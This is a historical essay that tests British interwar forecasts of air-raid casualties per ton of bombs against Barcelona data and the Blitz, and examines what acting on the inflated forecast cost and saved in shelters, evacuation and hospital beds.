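| Bombing of Barcelona | Tons | Casualties | Casualties per ton |
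|---|---|---|---|
| Raids of March 1938 | 42 | 3,000 | 71 |
| Nearly the whole war | 730 | about 12,600 | 17.2 |
| The whole war without the March raids | 688 | about 9,600 | about 14 |

The figures in the last row come from subtraction, which assumes that both reports counted casualties in the same way. If they did, the March raids accounted for 6 percent of the bombs and almost a quarter of the casualties. The department had based its rate on the deadliest three days it knew of, a mistake the Air Staff had avoided in 1924.

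Haldane, who had visited Spain to study its air-raid precautions, explains why those days were so deadly. Barcelona had almost no defence against aircraft, and half a million refugees had crowded into the city. Officially, there were 600,000 shelter places for a population of nearly two million, but he thought the real number of places was a little over half the official figure. He also quotes a newspaper count for the five weeks to 20 January, when 77 raids killed 273 people and wounded 456. That is about nine casualties per raid, compared with more than 200 in each of the March raids.

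The data were also poor. Haldane compared British newspaper reports of a raid on 31 January and found figures ranging from 300 to 1,000 deaths and from 24 to 48 bombs. For the March raids he gives 1,300 killed and 2,000 wounded by 41 tons of bombs, which would make the rate about 80 casualties per ton.

Even so, the department had a reason to look at the March raids. It was preparing for concentrated attacks meant to end a war quickly, and the March raids were an attempt to do that. Haldane also thought they gave the best idea of what Britain might expect. A careful planner might have kept 72 casualties per ton for the worst few days and used a much lower figure for a campaign of several weeks. At 700 tons a day, 72 casualties per ton gives about 50,000 casualties a day, while 17.2 gives about 12,000.

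It is unclear whether anyone had the chance to make that choice. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the Home Office passed the later figures to other departments, or how much weight anyone gave them. Until November 1938 the Home Office had no regular arrangement for sending the Ministry of Health reports from Spain.

### Haldane and other outside forecasters

Haldane was unusually well placed to disagree with the government. He had helped design gas masks in the First World War, served on a Cabinet committee on air defence from 1924 and been through several air raids in Spain. Before his last visit there, a Foreign Office official asked whether he would share what he learned, and he agreed. He returned in January 1938, but by the time he wrote his book, nobody in government had asked him any questions.

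He began his own forecast much as the Air Staff had, with deaths per ton of bombs. He calculated that German aeroplanes had killed 12 people per ton in England in 1917–18, and that the March raids on Barcelona had killed 32. He chose a figure of 20, which he considered rather low for modern aircraft, though it was slightly above the 17 that the planning rate implied. A single attack by 270 bombers carrying 400 tons would therefore kill about 8,000 people and wound 15,000. He thought a knock-out blow might kill between 50,000 and 100,000 Londoners.

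Haldane's range of 50,000 to 100,000 deaths was far below the official 600,000, although he expected each ton of bombs to kill more people. At 20 deaths per ton, his range implies between 2,500 and 5,000 tons. The official forecast assumed about 36,000 tons, because officials expected Germany to bomb at full strength for two months, whereas Haldane imagined a short attack in which it sacrificed perhaps half its air force.

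The Air Raid Defence League, a campaigning group, reached a similar position in June 1939. It expected 3,000 tons of bombs dropped over ten days to cause at least 200,000 casualties in crowded districts.

| Forecast | Tons | Casualties | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP Committee, 1924: first month | 1,575 | 78,750 | 50 |
| Committee of Imperial Defence, 1937: sixty days | about 36,000 (reconstructed) | 1,800,000 | 50 |
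| Haldane, 1938: one attack | 400 | 23,000 | 58 |
| Air Raid Defence League, 1939: ten days | 3,000 | at least 200,000 | at least 67 |

So the critics who were free to reject the government's rate chose higher ones. They disagreed with the government about how many bombs would fall and, in Haldane's case, about which kinds to fear.

The government had put most of its early effort into defence against gas, and in 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department still assumed that gas would make up a quarter of the bombs by weight. Haldane thought this was a mistake. His main evidence was an accident in Hamburg in 1928, when a tank released 11 tons of phosgene, a poisonous gas, on a warm Sunday afternoon. The gas put 300 people in hospital and killed ten. He reckoned that aircraft would need to drop about 15 tons of gas bombs to release that much phosgene. At the casualty rate of the 1917–18 air raids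 on England, the same weight of high explosive would have caused 600 casualties, with a far larger share of deaths. He concluded that explosive bombs might be fifty times as deadly as gas bombs.

Haldane was less accurate about incendiary bombs. He had once thought them as dangerous to London as explosives, a view close to Winston Churchill's, but changed his mind after learning that they had destroyed only about 23 buildings in Madrid. He acknowledged that Spanish houses may have contained less wood than British ones, and he expected fire to be much more dangerous in countries such as Japan. He still told British readers that incendiaries were a minor threat. Like the officials he criticised, he generalised from a few early attacks, which in this case led him to expect too little harm.

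### The forecast of panic

Planners feared the effect of bombing on people's minds at least as much as physical injuries. In 1924 the ARP Committee thought the most likely cause of chaos would be a "moral collapse" among the workers who ran vital public services. By 1938 the head of London's police wanted about 17,000 regular troops, in addition to 20,000 reserve constables, to control crowds leaving the city and prevent panic at stations. Army instructions issued in April 1939 described a scenario in which hungry refugees rushed soup kitchens in the suburbs and soldiers made them queue.

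In October 1938 eighteen psychiatrists sent the Ministry of Health a report suggesting that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss writes that, on the government's figures, this would have meant 3 to 4 million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. He does not show his calculation, but three times the 1.2 million injured in the 1937 forecast is 3.6 million. If he reached his figure this way, it included the errors in the forecast's tonnage and casualty rate, as well as any error in the three-to-one ratio.

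Little evidence supported the ratio. Titmuss went through thousands of official papers and found hardly a hint that the fear of a collapse in morale rested on much except "instinctive opinion". The ARP Committee had relied on the crowds in the Underground and on evidence from railways and factories about how raids, and rumours of raids, affected their workers. This evidence showed that people took shelter and sometimes stopped work, but not that they became mentally ill. In 1922 a War Office inquiry into shell shock had concluded that even the fighting in the First World War had produced no new nervous disorders.

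The best Spanish evidence went against the psychiatrists' warnings, although some of them cited Spain in support. In May 1939 the Ministry of Health obtained information from Professor Mira, who held the chair of psychiatry in Barcelona. He had seen no marked increase in acute psychoses or neuroses during the civil war, and hysteria and severe anxiety were very rare. He did draw attention to an increase in people injured by wild and careless driving. This was one doctor's account, and he might not have seen people who suffered at home without asking for help. But he had worked in a city that was bombed for much of the war, and he would probably have noticed a wave of mental illness on the scale the London specialists predicted.

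Haldane's observations were more mixed. In Madrid he saw people lean out of their windows to watch the bombers, and the trams kept running. In Barcelona the March raids did cause a panic, and about a quarter of the population fled to the countryside, but the government kept control and the city did not surrender. The planners therefore had some evidence that people would flee London en masse, but almost none that millions would become psychiatric patients.

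## 1940–1945: what the bombing of Britain did

Germany did not attempt a knock-out blow in September 1939, and the heavy bombing of British cities began a year later. On 7 September 1940 about 300 bombers, with some 600 fighters, attacked docks and oil installations along the lower Thames. Bryant (2021), in *London Blitz*, puts the day's deaths at around 1,000. German aircraft then bombed London every night but one until mid-November.

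Titmuss's chapter *The Challenge of London's Homeless* gives about 100 civilian deaths from bombing in June 1940, 300 in July, 1,150 in August and 6,700 in September. The 1937 forecast implied 300,000 deaths a month, 45 times the September figure. Even the 1924 forecast, which assumed a far lighter attack, implied about 26,000 deaths in London in the first month.

By the end of the war, enemy action had killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured 149,000. According to *Arithmetic of Stress*, even the worst 24 hours brought fewer casualties than the Air Staff's 1924 estimate of daily losses.

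Titmuss concluded that a metric ton of high explosive dropped at night on a large British city killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, most of them only slightly. In the London region between January and May 1941, each ton killed 3.7 people and injured 12.6, a total of 16.3 casualties. In Birmingham the rates were 4.2 and 11.7. The planning rate of 50 casualties per ton was therefore about three times too high for large cities. The Air Staff had also assumed that a third of casualties would die, but in London fewer than a quarter did. Together, the two errors made the forecast of deaths per ton four and a half times too high.

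### How many tons fell

As in the first war, the tonnage is much less certain than the number of casualties. The official total for the war is 71,000 metric tons. According to *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, an appendix to Titmuss's book, this total covers Northern Ireland, which the casualty totals leave out, and includes mines, oil bombs and small incendiaries as well as high explosive. It also includes 6,602 tons of flying bombs and rockets, counted at one ton per warhead.

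The Ministry of Home Security did not start a nationwide census of bombs until September 1941, when most of them had fallen. For earlier raids, officials estimated how many German aircraft had come and multiplied that number by an assumed bomb load. Sir Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command in 1940, wrote that radar estimates of aircraft numbers were sometimes wrong by three or four hundred percent.

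German claims of the tonnage dropped in seven heavy raids were 2.7 times the British estimates. The same ratio over the whole war would mean that piloted aircraft dropped 174,000 tons instead of about 64,000. Titmuss suspected some propaganda, but he also thought that many bombs had fallen unnoticed in the sea, in rivers and in remote country. The casualty rate per ton depends heavily on which figures are used. From 1940 to 1943, before the flying bombs, Britain suffered about 209,000 casualties from an estimated 62,300 tons, or 3.4 per ton. If the Germans dropped 2.7 times as much, the rate was 1.2 per ton.

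The figures for London differ almost as widely. The yearly totals in *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* add up to 93,094 casualties in the London region in 1940 and 1941, or 11 per ton using the British estimate of 8,200 tons. German records, reproduced in HyperWar's *Tons of High Explosive aimed at United Kingdom Cities*, put the high explosive aimed at London in 71 major night raids at 18,800 tons, which would lower the rate to 5. Some of those bombs missed London, but the German figure leaves out incendiaries, day raids and smaller night raids.

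In 1946 the Home Secretary gave Parliament a total of 12,745 tons for London over the whole war (Hansard (1946)), only 4 percent above the figure in Titmuss's appendix. This agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right if both came from the same counts of bombs found on the ground. The British estimates also give London an oddly small share of the bombs, 14 percent of the tonnage dropped on the country in 1940–41, although it suffered half the casualties. In the German records of major night raids, London was the target for about 61 percent of the high explosive. Perhaps the British total for the country, which officials worked out from aircraft, included many bombs that nobody on the ground found.

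Titmuss's figure of 15 to 20 casualties per ton is higher than 11 probably because it counts only high explosive, while the 8,200 tons include incendiaries and oil bombs. It is still the best figure to compare with the planning rate, since the Air Staff had also divided casualties by the weight of bombs known to have fallen on London. But it is based on bombs found in cities, so it would overstate the harm per ton of bombs that left German airfields.

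### Which part of the forecast was wrong

The table compares the numbers behind the 1937 forecast with those for the whole war. The first and last bombs on Britain fell 2,019 days apart.

| | 1937 forecast | Whole war | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons per day | 600 | 35 | 17 |
| Days | 60 | 2,019 | 0.03 |
| Total tons | 36,000 | 71,000 | 0.5 |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | 4.2 | 12 |
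| Casualties | 1,800,000 | 295,000 | 6 |

Germany dropped about twice the forecast tonnage, but over more than five years. The casualty forecast was six times too high because its casualty rate was twelve times too high and its tonnage was half the actual figure. With the correct tonnage, the forecast would have been twelve times too high.

This comparison is a little unfair to the planners, because they expected the bombs to fall on cities and many fell on fields. London in 1940–41 is a better test of the attack they had in mind. Its 93,094 casualties were about one nineteenth of the forecast. With the British tonnage, this error divides equally, since the forecast had 4.4 times too many bombs and 4.4 times too many casualties per ton. With the German tonnage, it had 1.9 times too many bombs and ten times too many casualties per ton. Titmuss blamed the casualty rate more than the tonnage,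 which fits the German figures better than his own. (The forecast was for British cities in general, so London alone makes it look somewhat worse than it was. Casualties in the whole of Britain in those two years were about a tenth of the forecast.)

Both British and German figures show that the bombing was slower than expected. The Air Staff had spoken of 3,500 tons on the first day and 700 tons a day for a fortnight, or almost 10,000 tons. The British estimated that piloted aircraft dropped less than that on London in the entire war. According to German records, the major night raids up to mid-November 1940 dropped about 13,650 tons, or about 200 tons a night. The most the Germans claimed to have dropped on London in a single attack was 1,184 tons.

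Brett Holman draws the same contrast in Airminded, using the Home Office's higher casualty rate and counting only deaths and serious injuries. The expected knock-out blow would have been about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz, but would have killed or seriously injured only about ten times as many people as the bombing of the whole war. The first comparison matters more to a hospital planner, because patients who arrive over five years can use the same beds in turn.

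### London with London, country with country

Bombing in the First World War caused 16 casualties per ton nationally, a rate that combines London with open country. It is close to the 15 to 20 per ton in cities during the Blitz only because of that mix, so the match does not make it a good forecast.

| Casualties per ton | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| London | 44 (night aeroplane raids, corrected tonnage) | 16 (January to May 1941) |
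| Whole country | 16 to 18 | 3.4 (piloted aircraft, 1940–43) |

The rate fell to about a third of its earlier level in London and to about a fifth in the country as a whole. The earlier national rate and the later London rate were both 16 by coincidence. An official who had chosen the national rate in 1924 would have forecast the Blitz well, but only by wrongly assuming that bombs on a crowded capital would do no more harm than bombs scattered between London and the Norfolk countryside.

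Barcelona was a much better guide. Its rate for nearly the whole civil war was 17.2 casualties per ton, close to London's 16.3, and the separate rates for deaths and injuries also matched. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because the reports from Spain were so unreliable. But anyone looking in 1939 for the case most like the one they feared would rightly have picked the long bombing of Barcelona over the sixteen night raids of 1917–18.

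### Why a ton of bombs did less harm

Population density explains most of the gap in risk between the city and the country. It made a sevenfold difference within the London region. People in outer boroughs such as Wandsworth and Hampstead ran about a third of the risk of people in Bermondsey or Westminster.

Even the most crowded districts in the middle of London suffered only about 20 casualties per ton, so density does not explain why the planning rate was too high there. The reworked rate of 38 from the night raids of 1917–18 is still almost twice that.

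The German switch to night bombing cannot account for this either, because the Air Staff had taken its 50 from night raids.

Bigger bombs may have helped lower the casualty rate per ton. Many of the bombs in 1917 weighed 50 kilograms, while British researchers in 1940 took 250 kilograms as a typical size. A ton of the smaller bombs can hit twenty places, compared with four for the larger ones, and a bomb five times as heavy does not kill five times as many people if the smaller bomb would have killed most of those within reach. Titmuss lists the type of bomb among many influences on the rate but does not estimate its effect.

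### Whether precautions defeated the forecast

A more generous explanation is that officials forecast a catastrophe, the government responded by building shelters and moving children out of the cities, and the catastrophe was smaller as a result. If so, the forecast was wrong because the government acted on it. Titmuss thought that precautions and the year's delay before the attack were part of the explanation, and his figures can be used to estimate how large a part.

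In *Argument of Strain*, the chapter on civilian morale, Titmuss reports that 60 percent of people in inner London slept in their homes in November 1940 instead of going to a shelter. Another 27 percent slept in household shelters, mostly in gardens, 4 percent in Tube stations and 9 percent in other communal shelters. In December the Ministry of Home Security surveyed several South London boroughs and found that only about half the people who had a shelter within easy reach, and plenty of time to get there, had used it. The ministry estimated that if all of these people had gone, deaths and serious injuries among people exposed to 250-kilogram bombs would have fallen by half.

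That estimate implies how much safer a shelter was. Call the risk inside a shelter 1 and the risk outside *r*. With half the people in shelters, the average risk is (1 + *r*) ÷ 2. If sending everyone to a shelter halves the average, then

1 = (1 + *r*) ÷ 4, so *r* = 3

People who stayed outside shelters therefore ran three times the risk. If the risk to a sheltered person is set at 1, the average with 40 percent of Londoners in shelters was 2.2, compared with 3 if nobody had sheltered. Without shelters, London would have had roughly 36 percent more casualties, or about 22 per ton instead of 16. This estimate assumes that shelters prevented slight injuries as well as they prevented serious ones, and that the South London survey was typical. *The History of the R E Department*, an account of the ministry's research branch, also reports that ministry investigators at bombed sites found little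 fault with the Anderson garden shelter or the Morrison table shelter.

Evacuation had a smaller effect. Titmuss's figures imply that Greater London had about 8.5 million people in mid-1939, 7.6 million civilians in mid-1940 and 6.7 million a year later. Some of those who left had joined the forces or followed their factories elsewhere. Even if we attribute the entire fall to evacuation and use the lowest population for the whole Blitz, the rate without shelters or evacuation would have been about 28 casualties per ton.

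Without precautions, London would have had about 160,000 casualties in 1940–41 instead of 93,000, still far fewer than the 1.8 million forecast. The planning rate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs would have been nearly double the rate for London as a whole. Precautions spared many people, but they account for only a small part of the error.

They may account for more of it in the most crowded districts, where the same allowances raise the rate from 20 to about 35, within the range of 31 to 58 that the sixteen night raids could support. So the old rate may have been about right for the densest parts of an unprotected city, and the main mistake may have been to apply it to every ton. But the old rate already included some benefit from sheltering, which counts against this explanation.

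The delay helped in some ways, but it also gave people time to return to London. About 1.4 million people left Greater London around the outbreak of war, and then so many came back that the city had roughly half a million more people in the summer of 1940 than at the end of September 1939. About 900,000 left during the following year of bombing, fewer than had left before it began. An attack in 1939 would have hit an emptier city with worse shelters, and it is hard to say which difference would have mattered more.

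### The survivors without homes

The casualty forecast was far too high, but planners badly underestimated how many people would lose their homes. In London in the autumn of 1940, an average ton of high explosive destroyed ten houses, made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80. It left 80 people homeless for a time and 35 for good. Titmuss calculated that bombing drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian killed. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people in Britain had been homeless at some point, which works out at around 50 for each death.

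Before the war the government expected to lose at least 500,000 houses in the first year, with one or two million more damaged. By May 1944 German bombs had destroyed about 175,000, made 201,000 temporarily uninhabitable and damaged another three million, although perhaps a quarter of these were the same houses hit again. The planners had therefore overestimated how many houses would be destroyed but underestimated the damage overall. They had also expected many more bombs a day than fell, so they greatly underestimated the damage from each ton.

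They missed that most of the people in those houses would survive. The casualty forecast probably made this harder to see, because someone preparing for hundreds of thousands of deaths a month thinks first of hospitals and burials, and doesn't set aside blankets for people they expect to be dead.

The government made the authorities that ran poor relief responsible for homeless people, who were expected to stay in rest centres for only a few hours. For nearly five months the Treasury refused to lend the centres blankets, partly because local residents might use them and local authorities were supposed to pay for their own residents. Smaller raids in the summer of 1940 gave some warning. On half a dozen occasions a single raid made more than 1,000 people homeless in one town, and in July the Women's Voluntary Services told the Ministry of Health that people were likely to stay much longer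 than planned. The ministry did not circulate this advice until the last day of August, and then only to its regional officers.

A week later the heavy raids began. After nineteen days, 25,000 people were living in London's rest centres. In one Stepney school, 200 to 300 people shared seven basins and used ten pails and coal scuttles as lavatories. The centres were short of bedding, and for days on end the food was little more than bread, margarine, tinned meat and tea.

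About a third of those 25,000 people had left their homes because of unexploded bombs, some of them imaginary. In 1934 the Air Staff had suggested that half of all bombs might fail to explode at once, which was another forecast that proved too high. The true share of high-explosive bombs was probably between 5 and 10 percent. Yet at the end of November more than 3,000 suspected bombs in London were still waiting for disposal squads. A government can greatly overestimate the number of dangerous events and still be unprepared for them if nobody has worked out how each one will affect the people living nearby.

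The casualty figures also leave out deaths that bombs did not cause directly. More old people fell in the blackout, more children drowned in emergency water tanks, and more babies suffocated in crowded beds on basement floors. Titmuss counted about 6,500 extra accidental deaths among children and old people in the early years of the war, roughly a tenth of the number of civilians killed by enemy action.

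### The psychiatric forecast

The forecast of 3 to 4 million psychiatric cases depended on an inflated forecast of physical casualties, so it is fairer to test only the psychiatrists' ratio of two or three psychiatric cases to each physical casualty. Britain had about 183,500 physical casualties in 1940 and 1941, so the ratio predicts between 370,000 and 550,000 psychiatric cases.

Titmuss found that hospitals and clinics saw fewer patients with neurotic illnesses during the raids. The psychiatrist C. P. Blacker studied more than 28,000 clinic cases from 1940 to 1942 and reported that doctors connected only about 3 percent with air raids. At least a third of those patients had a history of psychiatric trouble. Suicides among women were a fifth lower in 1941 than before the war. People also kept going to work. The Ministry of Home Security found that damage to a worker's house was the only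 important reason for staying away after a raid, and workers who lost their homes for good missed about six days on average.

These figures depend on people seeking treatment and doctors giving a psychiatric diagnosis, so they don't fully measure distress. In a doctoral thesis on wartime psychiatry, Croft (2016) finds that doctors disagreed about how much neurosis there was among civilians, and argues that official policy helped sustain the story that there had been little. Some people certainly broke down for a while. Government observers who went to Coventry the day after its great raid in November 1940 saw greater shock than in the East End, widespread feelings of helplessness and "many open signs of hysteria" (MOI Digital, *Summary of Special Report on Coventry*, 1940).

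Titmuss did not deny that people were afraid. He mentioned research linking bombing to perforated stomach ulcers, and allowed that some psychological harm might appear only after the war. The most common clear symptom was bed-wetting among children, which observers attributed mainly to separation from their families. Much of it therefore came from evacuation, a precaution against bombing.

Hidden distress might well have been common, but it is much harder to believe that several hundred thousand people needed psychiatric treatment and left so little trace in the clinics, in the suicide figures or at work. The psychiatrists had based their forecasts largely on soldiers who broke down in the First World War, and assumed that civilians, without military discipline, would do worse. Titmuss thought civilians might have had the advantage, since most could stay with their families, had useful work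 and could leave if the strain became too great.

### Bernal and Garwood's forecast for Coventry

One wartime forecast has a much better reputation. In June 1940, *An investigation of probable air raid damage* (Bernal and Garwood, 1940) estimated what an intense attack would do to Coventry. The physicist J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, a colleague at the Ministry of Home Security, marked points on large-scale maps of the city to represent 250-kilogram bombs and estimated the damage and casualties around each one, rather than multiplying tonnage by a casualty rate. The Germans made such an attack on the night of 14 November, so the forecast could be compared with the results.

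*Science at War*, a 1947 government book, said that about 500 bombers attacked, as the forecast had assumed, and that a later survey "exactly confirmed" the predicted damage and casualties. Titmuss objected in a footnote that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half as many bombs as Bernal and Garwood had assumed.

The objection about aircraft is disputable because sources differ on how many there were. An RAF despatch published in The Gazette in 1948 gives nearly 500, while the historian Martin Gilbert (2008) gives 300. The number of bombs matters more. If half the expected bombs caused all the predicted casualties, each bomb caused twice as many as Bernal and Garwood had predicted, and their total was right because two errors cancelled out.

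The true error may have been larger, because much of Coventry's population was sleeping elsewhere. Historic Coventry, a local history site, gives an official population of 238,400 and estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 of them were staying outside the city around the time of the raid. Unless the forecast allowed for this, an exact match would mean that, for the number of people actually there, each bomb was two and a half to three and a half times as deadly as Bernal and Garwood had predicted.

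It is also unclear how anyone could have established an exact match. Gilbert says that 500 tons of explosives killed 507 people in Coventry and seriously injured 420, or about one death per ton. Titmuss says that Coventry's rate was very similar to Birmingham's, which was about four. Estimates of the tonnage dropped on Coventry evidently differed widely.

An error by a factor of two or three would be about as large as the error in the planning rate, but in the opposite direction. The method was still an advance. It started from what a bomb of a known size does to the buildings and people around it, so researchers could correct each step as they surveyed more raids, and could see what would change if people took shelter or left. Neither was possible with a figure of 50 casualties per ton. But Bernal and Garwood paid little attention to how many houses the raid would damage, and none to where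 their residents would go.

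## What acting on the forecast cost and what it saved

A forecast that turns out too high may still have been right to act on. People insure their houses against fire without expecting one. Similarly, a planning figure, the amount of harm people prepare for, can sensibly be higher than their prediction if being caught unprepared would do much more harm than preparing unnecessarily.

A simple rule, known in weather forecasting as the cost-loss rule, tells a planner when to prepare. Call the cost of preparing *C*, the loss that preparing would prevent *L*, and the probability of the harm *p*. Someone who prepares pays *C* whatever happens. Someone who does not prepare loses *p* × *L* on average. Preparing is therefore worthwhile when

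*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

In September 1939, a hospital could send a sick patient home to free a bed for an air-raid casualty. Suppose that going without the bed would harm a casualty ten times as much as leaving early would harm the patient. Then *C* ÷ *L* is one tenth, and the hospital should empty the bed if there is more than a 10 percent chance that a casualty will need it.

The chance that casualties will need a bed falls with each bed added. Suppose a planner estimated a 70 percent chance of no serious raids in the first month, a 25 percent chance of raids that would fill 50,000 extra beds, and a 5 percent chance of a knock-out blow that would fill 400,000. The most likely number of extra beds needed is zero, and the average is 32,500. There is a 30 percent chance that casualties will need the first 50,000 beds, so hospitals should empty those. There is only a 5 percent chance that they will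 need the other 350,000, so hospitals should leave the patients in them. The planning figure is therefore 50,000, which is above the average but far below the worst case. If a wounded person stood to lose 25 times as much from going without a bed as a patient would from giving one up, emptying a bed would be justified at any chance above 4 percent, and hospitals should empty all 400,000.

These numbers are invented, but a real planner needed at least a rough idea of each quantity. The casualty forecast gave only the size of the worst case. Titmuss says in *The Expected Consequences* that officials had a duty to consider the worst. They also had to judge how likely it was and how preparing for it would affect other people.

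### The emptied hospitals

The government planned to send about 100,000 hospital patients home when war came. Titmuss reports in his chapter *Hospitals in Transition* that hospitals applied the instructions so strictly that they sent home about 140,000 in roughly two days. Over the whole war, hospitals treated about 40 percent fewer air-raid casualties than the number of patients they sent home in those two days.

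The patients sent home included 7,000 or 8,000 people with tuberculosis, some of whom could infect their families. London hospitals reserved about two thirds of their maternity beds for casualties, and some were turning mothers away a week before the war began. An almoner, or hospital social worker, wrote that the nation had "inflicted such untold suffering on itself as precaution against potential suffering". She described people with operable cancer going home untreated, and bedridden patients going to relatives who might already have left the city.

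Her examples show why hospitals should have chosen patients more carefully. Someone waiting for a minor operation might lose little by going home, but a patient with early cancer could lose as much as a wounded person without a bed. For the cancer patient, *C* ÷ *L* would be close to 1, so emptying the bed would be justified only if it was almost certain to be needed.

Within weeks the Ministry of Health wanted some of the beds back for the sick. It still thought air raids as likely as before, so *p* had not changed, but it had learned how much harm the empty beds were doing, which raised its estimate of *C*. The voluntary hospitals, charities that ran less than a third of the country's beds, were slow to agree. The government was paying £100,000 a week for beds kept empty, but the hospitals bore most of the cost of treating ordinary patients, so they lost money when they gave a casualty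 bed to a sick person.

During the Blitz, the country always had at least 70,000 vacant casualty beds between October 1940 and March 1941, according to *Hospitals in Demand*. Yet by December waiting lists had grown so long that the ministry told hospitals to admit sick civilians freely. *Hospitals for the Sick* reports that an incomplete inquiry in 1942 found more than 43,000 civilians waiting for treatment in England and Wales, and that mental hospitals and similar institutions gave up more than 25,000 beds. Overcrowding in the mental hospitals rose from about 2 percent in 1938 to 16 percent in 1940, and more of their patients died, particularly from tuberculosis.

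The casualty forecast explains only part of the shortage of hospital beds. By 1940 the government was also reserving beds for a possible invasion and for a growing army, and bombs had damaged some hospitals. Beds had been short in peacetime too, when about 100,000 people were waiting for a place in a voluntary hospital on a typical day.

Beds also turned out to be a poor measure of what a bombed city needed. About half the casualties admitted to hospital needed surgery within six to twelve hours, so a hospital could run short of surgeons with beds still empty. Some surgical teams worked to exhaustion while others at a neighbouring hospital had nothing to do.

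### Churchill's complaint

In the autumn of 1941 Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, asked for 4,000 heavy bombers to break German morale. Prime Minister Winston Churchill warned him against expecting too much from bombing and reminded him how badly the Air Staff had misled the government before the war. Biddle (2002), in *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare*, quotes Churchill's complaint that the government had set up 750,000 beds for air-raid casualties and had never needed more than 6,000.

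Biddle places the exchange in September. Another published text of the same minute gives the date as 7 October 1941 and the number of beds as 250,000, a third of the number in Biddle's version. The lower figure is almost certainly right. By May 1940 the emergency hospital scheme had allotted 263,000 beds in England and Wales to casualties. Before the war the Ministry of Health had found room for only about 500,000 beds of all kinds in the hospitals and institutions it could use. Hansard's *HC Deb 08 October 1940 vol 365 cc261-352* (1940) also records Churchill telling the Commons that the first hospital arrangements were for a quarter of a million casualties.

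His figure of 6,000 was a little low. The number of raid casualties in hospital reached 7,380 in September 1940, the worst month of continuous bombing. On these figures, the government had set aside about 36 beds for each one it needed at the peak, compared with 125 in Biddle's version of the complaint.

Even a ratio of 36 to one doesn't show that officials were wrong to set aside so many beds, because they had to decide before anyone knew how heavy the raids would be. The ratio is better evidence against the forecast, which predicted more than 400,000 casualties in hospital after four weeks of bombing.

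### Fear of bombing at Munich

Churchill also wrote that the Air Staff's exaggerated picture of bombing had depressed ministers and "played a definite part in the desertion of Czecho-Slovakia". At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. This was part of appeasement, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain's wider policy of settling German grievances by negotiation.

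Several historians have also linked appeasement to fear of air attack. Airminded's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005) summarises a book by Uri Bialer, who argued that years of warnings from the Air Ministry, the Foreign Office and others had narrowed the government's choices by the time of Munich. Germany also seemed overwhelmingly superior in the air by then, in his account. History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* calls terror of bombing a key influence on appeasement, and quotes Correlli Barnett's judgement that the British "were obsessed by fear of the bomber". Many people talked about the end of civilisation during the Munich crisis, and Brett Holman finds in Airminded's *The end of the world as we know it* that those who explained what they meant were usually thinking of air war.

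A. J. P. Taylor rejected this explanation in 1961. He thought Chamberlain was moved by the rights of German speakers in Czechoslovakia, not by military weakness or fear of air attack. Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* reviews six decades of argument and finds no consensus. Some historians stress the economic limits on rearmament. Zara Steiner put more weight on Chamberlain's misreading of Hitler, his fear of risk and his obsession with keeping the peace. Chamberlain's first biographer, Keith Feiling, described a man who hated war and thought he could not ask Britons to die to stop a German-speaking minority from leaving Czechoslovakia.

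These motives are hard to separate. W. N. Medlicott believed that Chamberlain wanted to gain time until Britain had finished its defence preparations in 1939, and a minister who wants more time to build fighters is partly acting on a fear of bombers. Taylor's position seems too strong, given that the government's planners were expecting hundreds of thousands of deaths. Just after the crisis, the Admiralty warned the Cabinet that air attacks on London might cause "a temporary paralysis" of parts of the administration. But Churchill was not a neutral witness, because he had spread the same fear in 1934, when he predicted millions would flee London, and in 1941 he was looking for reasons to doubt the Air Staff.

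The forecast rate of 50 casualties per ton probably made little difference at Munich. If the Air Staff had kept its tonnage estimate but used the rate London later suffered, the 1937 forecast would still have implied about 133,000 deaths in sixty days, more than twice the civilian deaths from enemy action in Britain during the whole war. It is hard to imagine ministers finding that reassuring. If fear of bombing did shape their decision, the belief that Germany could and would attempt a knock-out blow probably mattered more than the casualty rate.

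### Homes, insurance and gas

Planners had also made little provision for people who lost their homes. In *The War and the People* (1950), her review of Titmuss's book, the social scientist Barbara Wootton points out that officials expected so much damage to property that they thought insurance impossible, yet they assumed that people with minor injuries would go home after treatment.

The damage forecast also delayed insurance, which the Cabinet had ruled out in 1937. In October 1940, after a month of heavy bombing, Churchill announced a compulsory national scheme that would also cover earlier losses. He said the government could now afford this because the damage had been much lighter than expected.

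Germany never dropped gas on Britain, so the special decontamination services went unused. They may still have been worth having, because gas was a known weapon and Germany might have been more tempted to use it against people with no protection. The amount of early effort that went into gas is harder to justify, especially after Haldane showed in 1938 that the same weight of explosive was likely to be much deadlier.

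### What the preparations saved

Shelters prevented roughly 34,000 casualties in London in 1940 and 1941, including perhaps 7,000 or 8,000 deaths, if the survey evidence from South London was typical. Churchill claimed a much larger effect in his October 1940 speech. He divided 180 deaths in London on one night by 251 tons of bombs, and compared the result with ten deaths per ton in built-up areas in the first war. He said better shelters were the only possible explanation for this thirteenfold fall. But the tonnage came from a German announcement, and he had chosen a single night. Titmuss's rate of 3.7 deaths per ton for London implies a fall of less than threefold, and shelters can explain only part of that.

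Evacuation probably saved fewer people, because so many returned before the bombing began. It was impressively organised, though. Wootton notes that the authorities moved 1.1 million people in the first evacuation without a single accident, although this was only 45 percent of the number expected.

The evacuation also had an unplanned effect. Reports about the condition of the evacuated mothers and children shocked the public, and in *Unfinished Business* Titmuss describes this as one cause of the wartime growth in welfare services. The number of school dinners served daily in England and Wales rose from 130,000 in July 1940 to 1,650,000 in February 1945. The casualty forecast deserves little credit for this, since Titmuss also attributes the growth to the evacuation from Dunkirk, the bombing and worries about children's diets.

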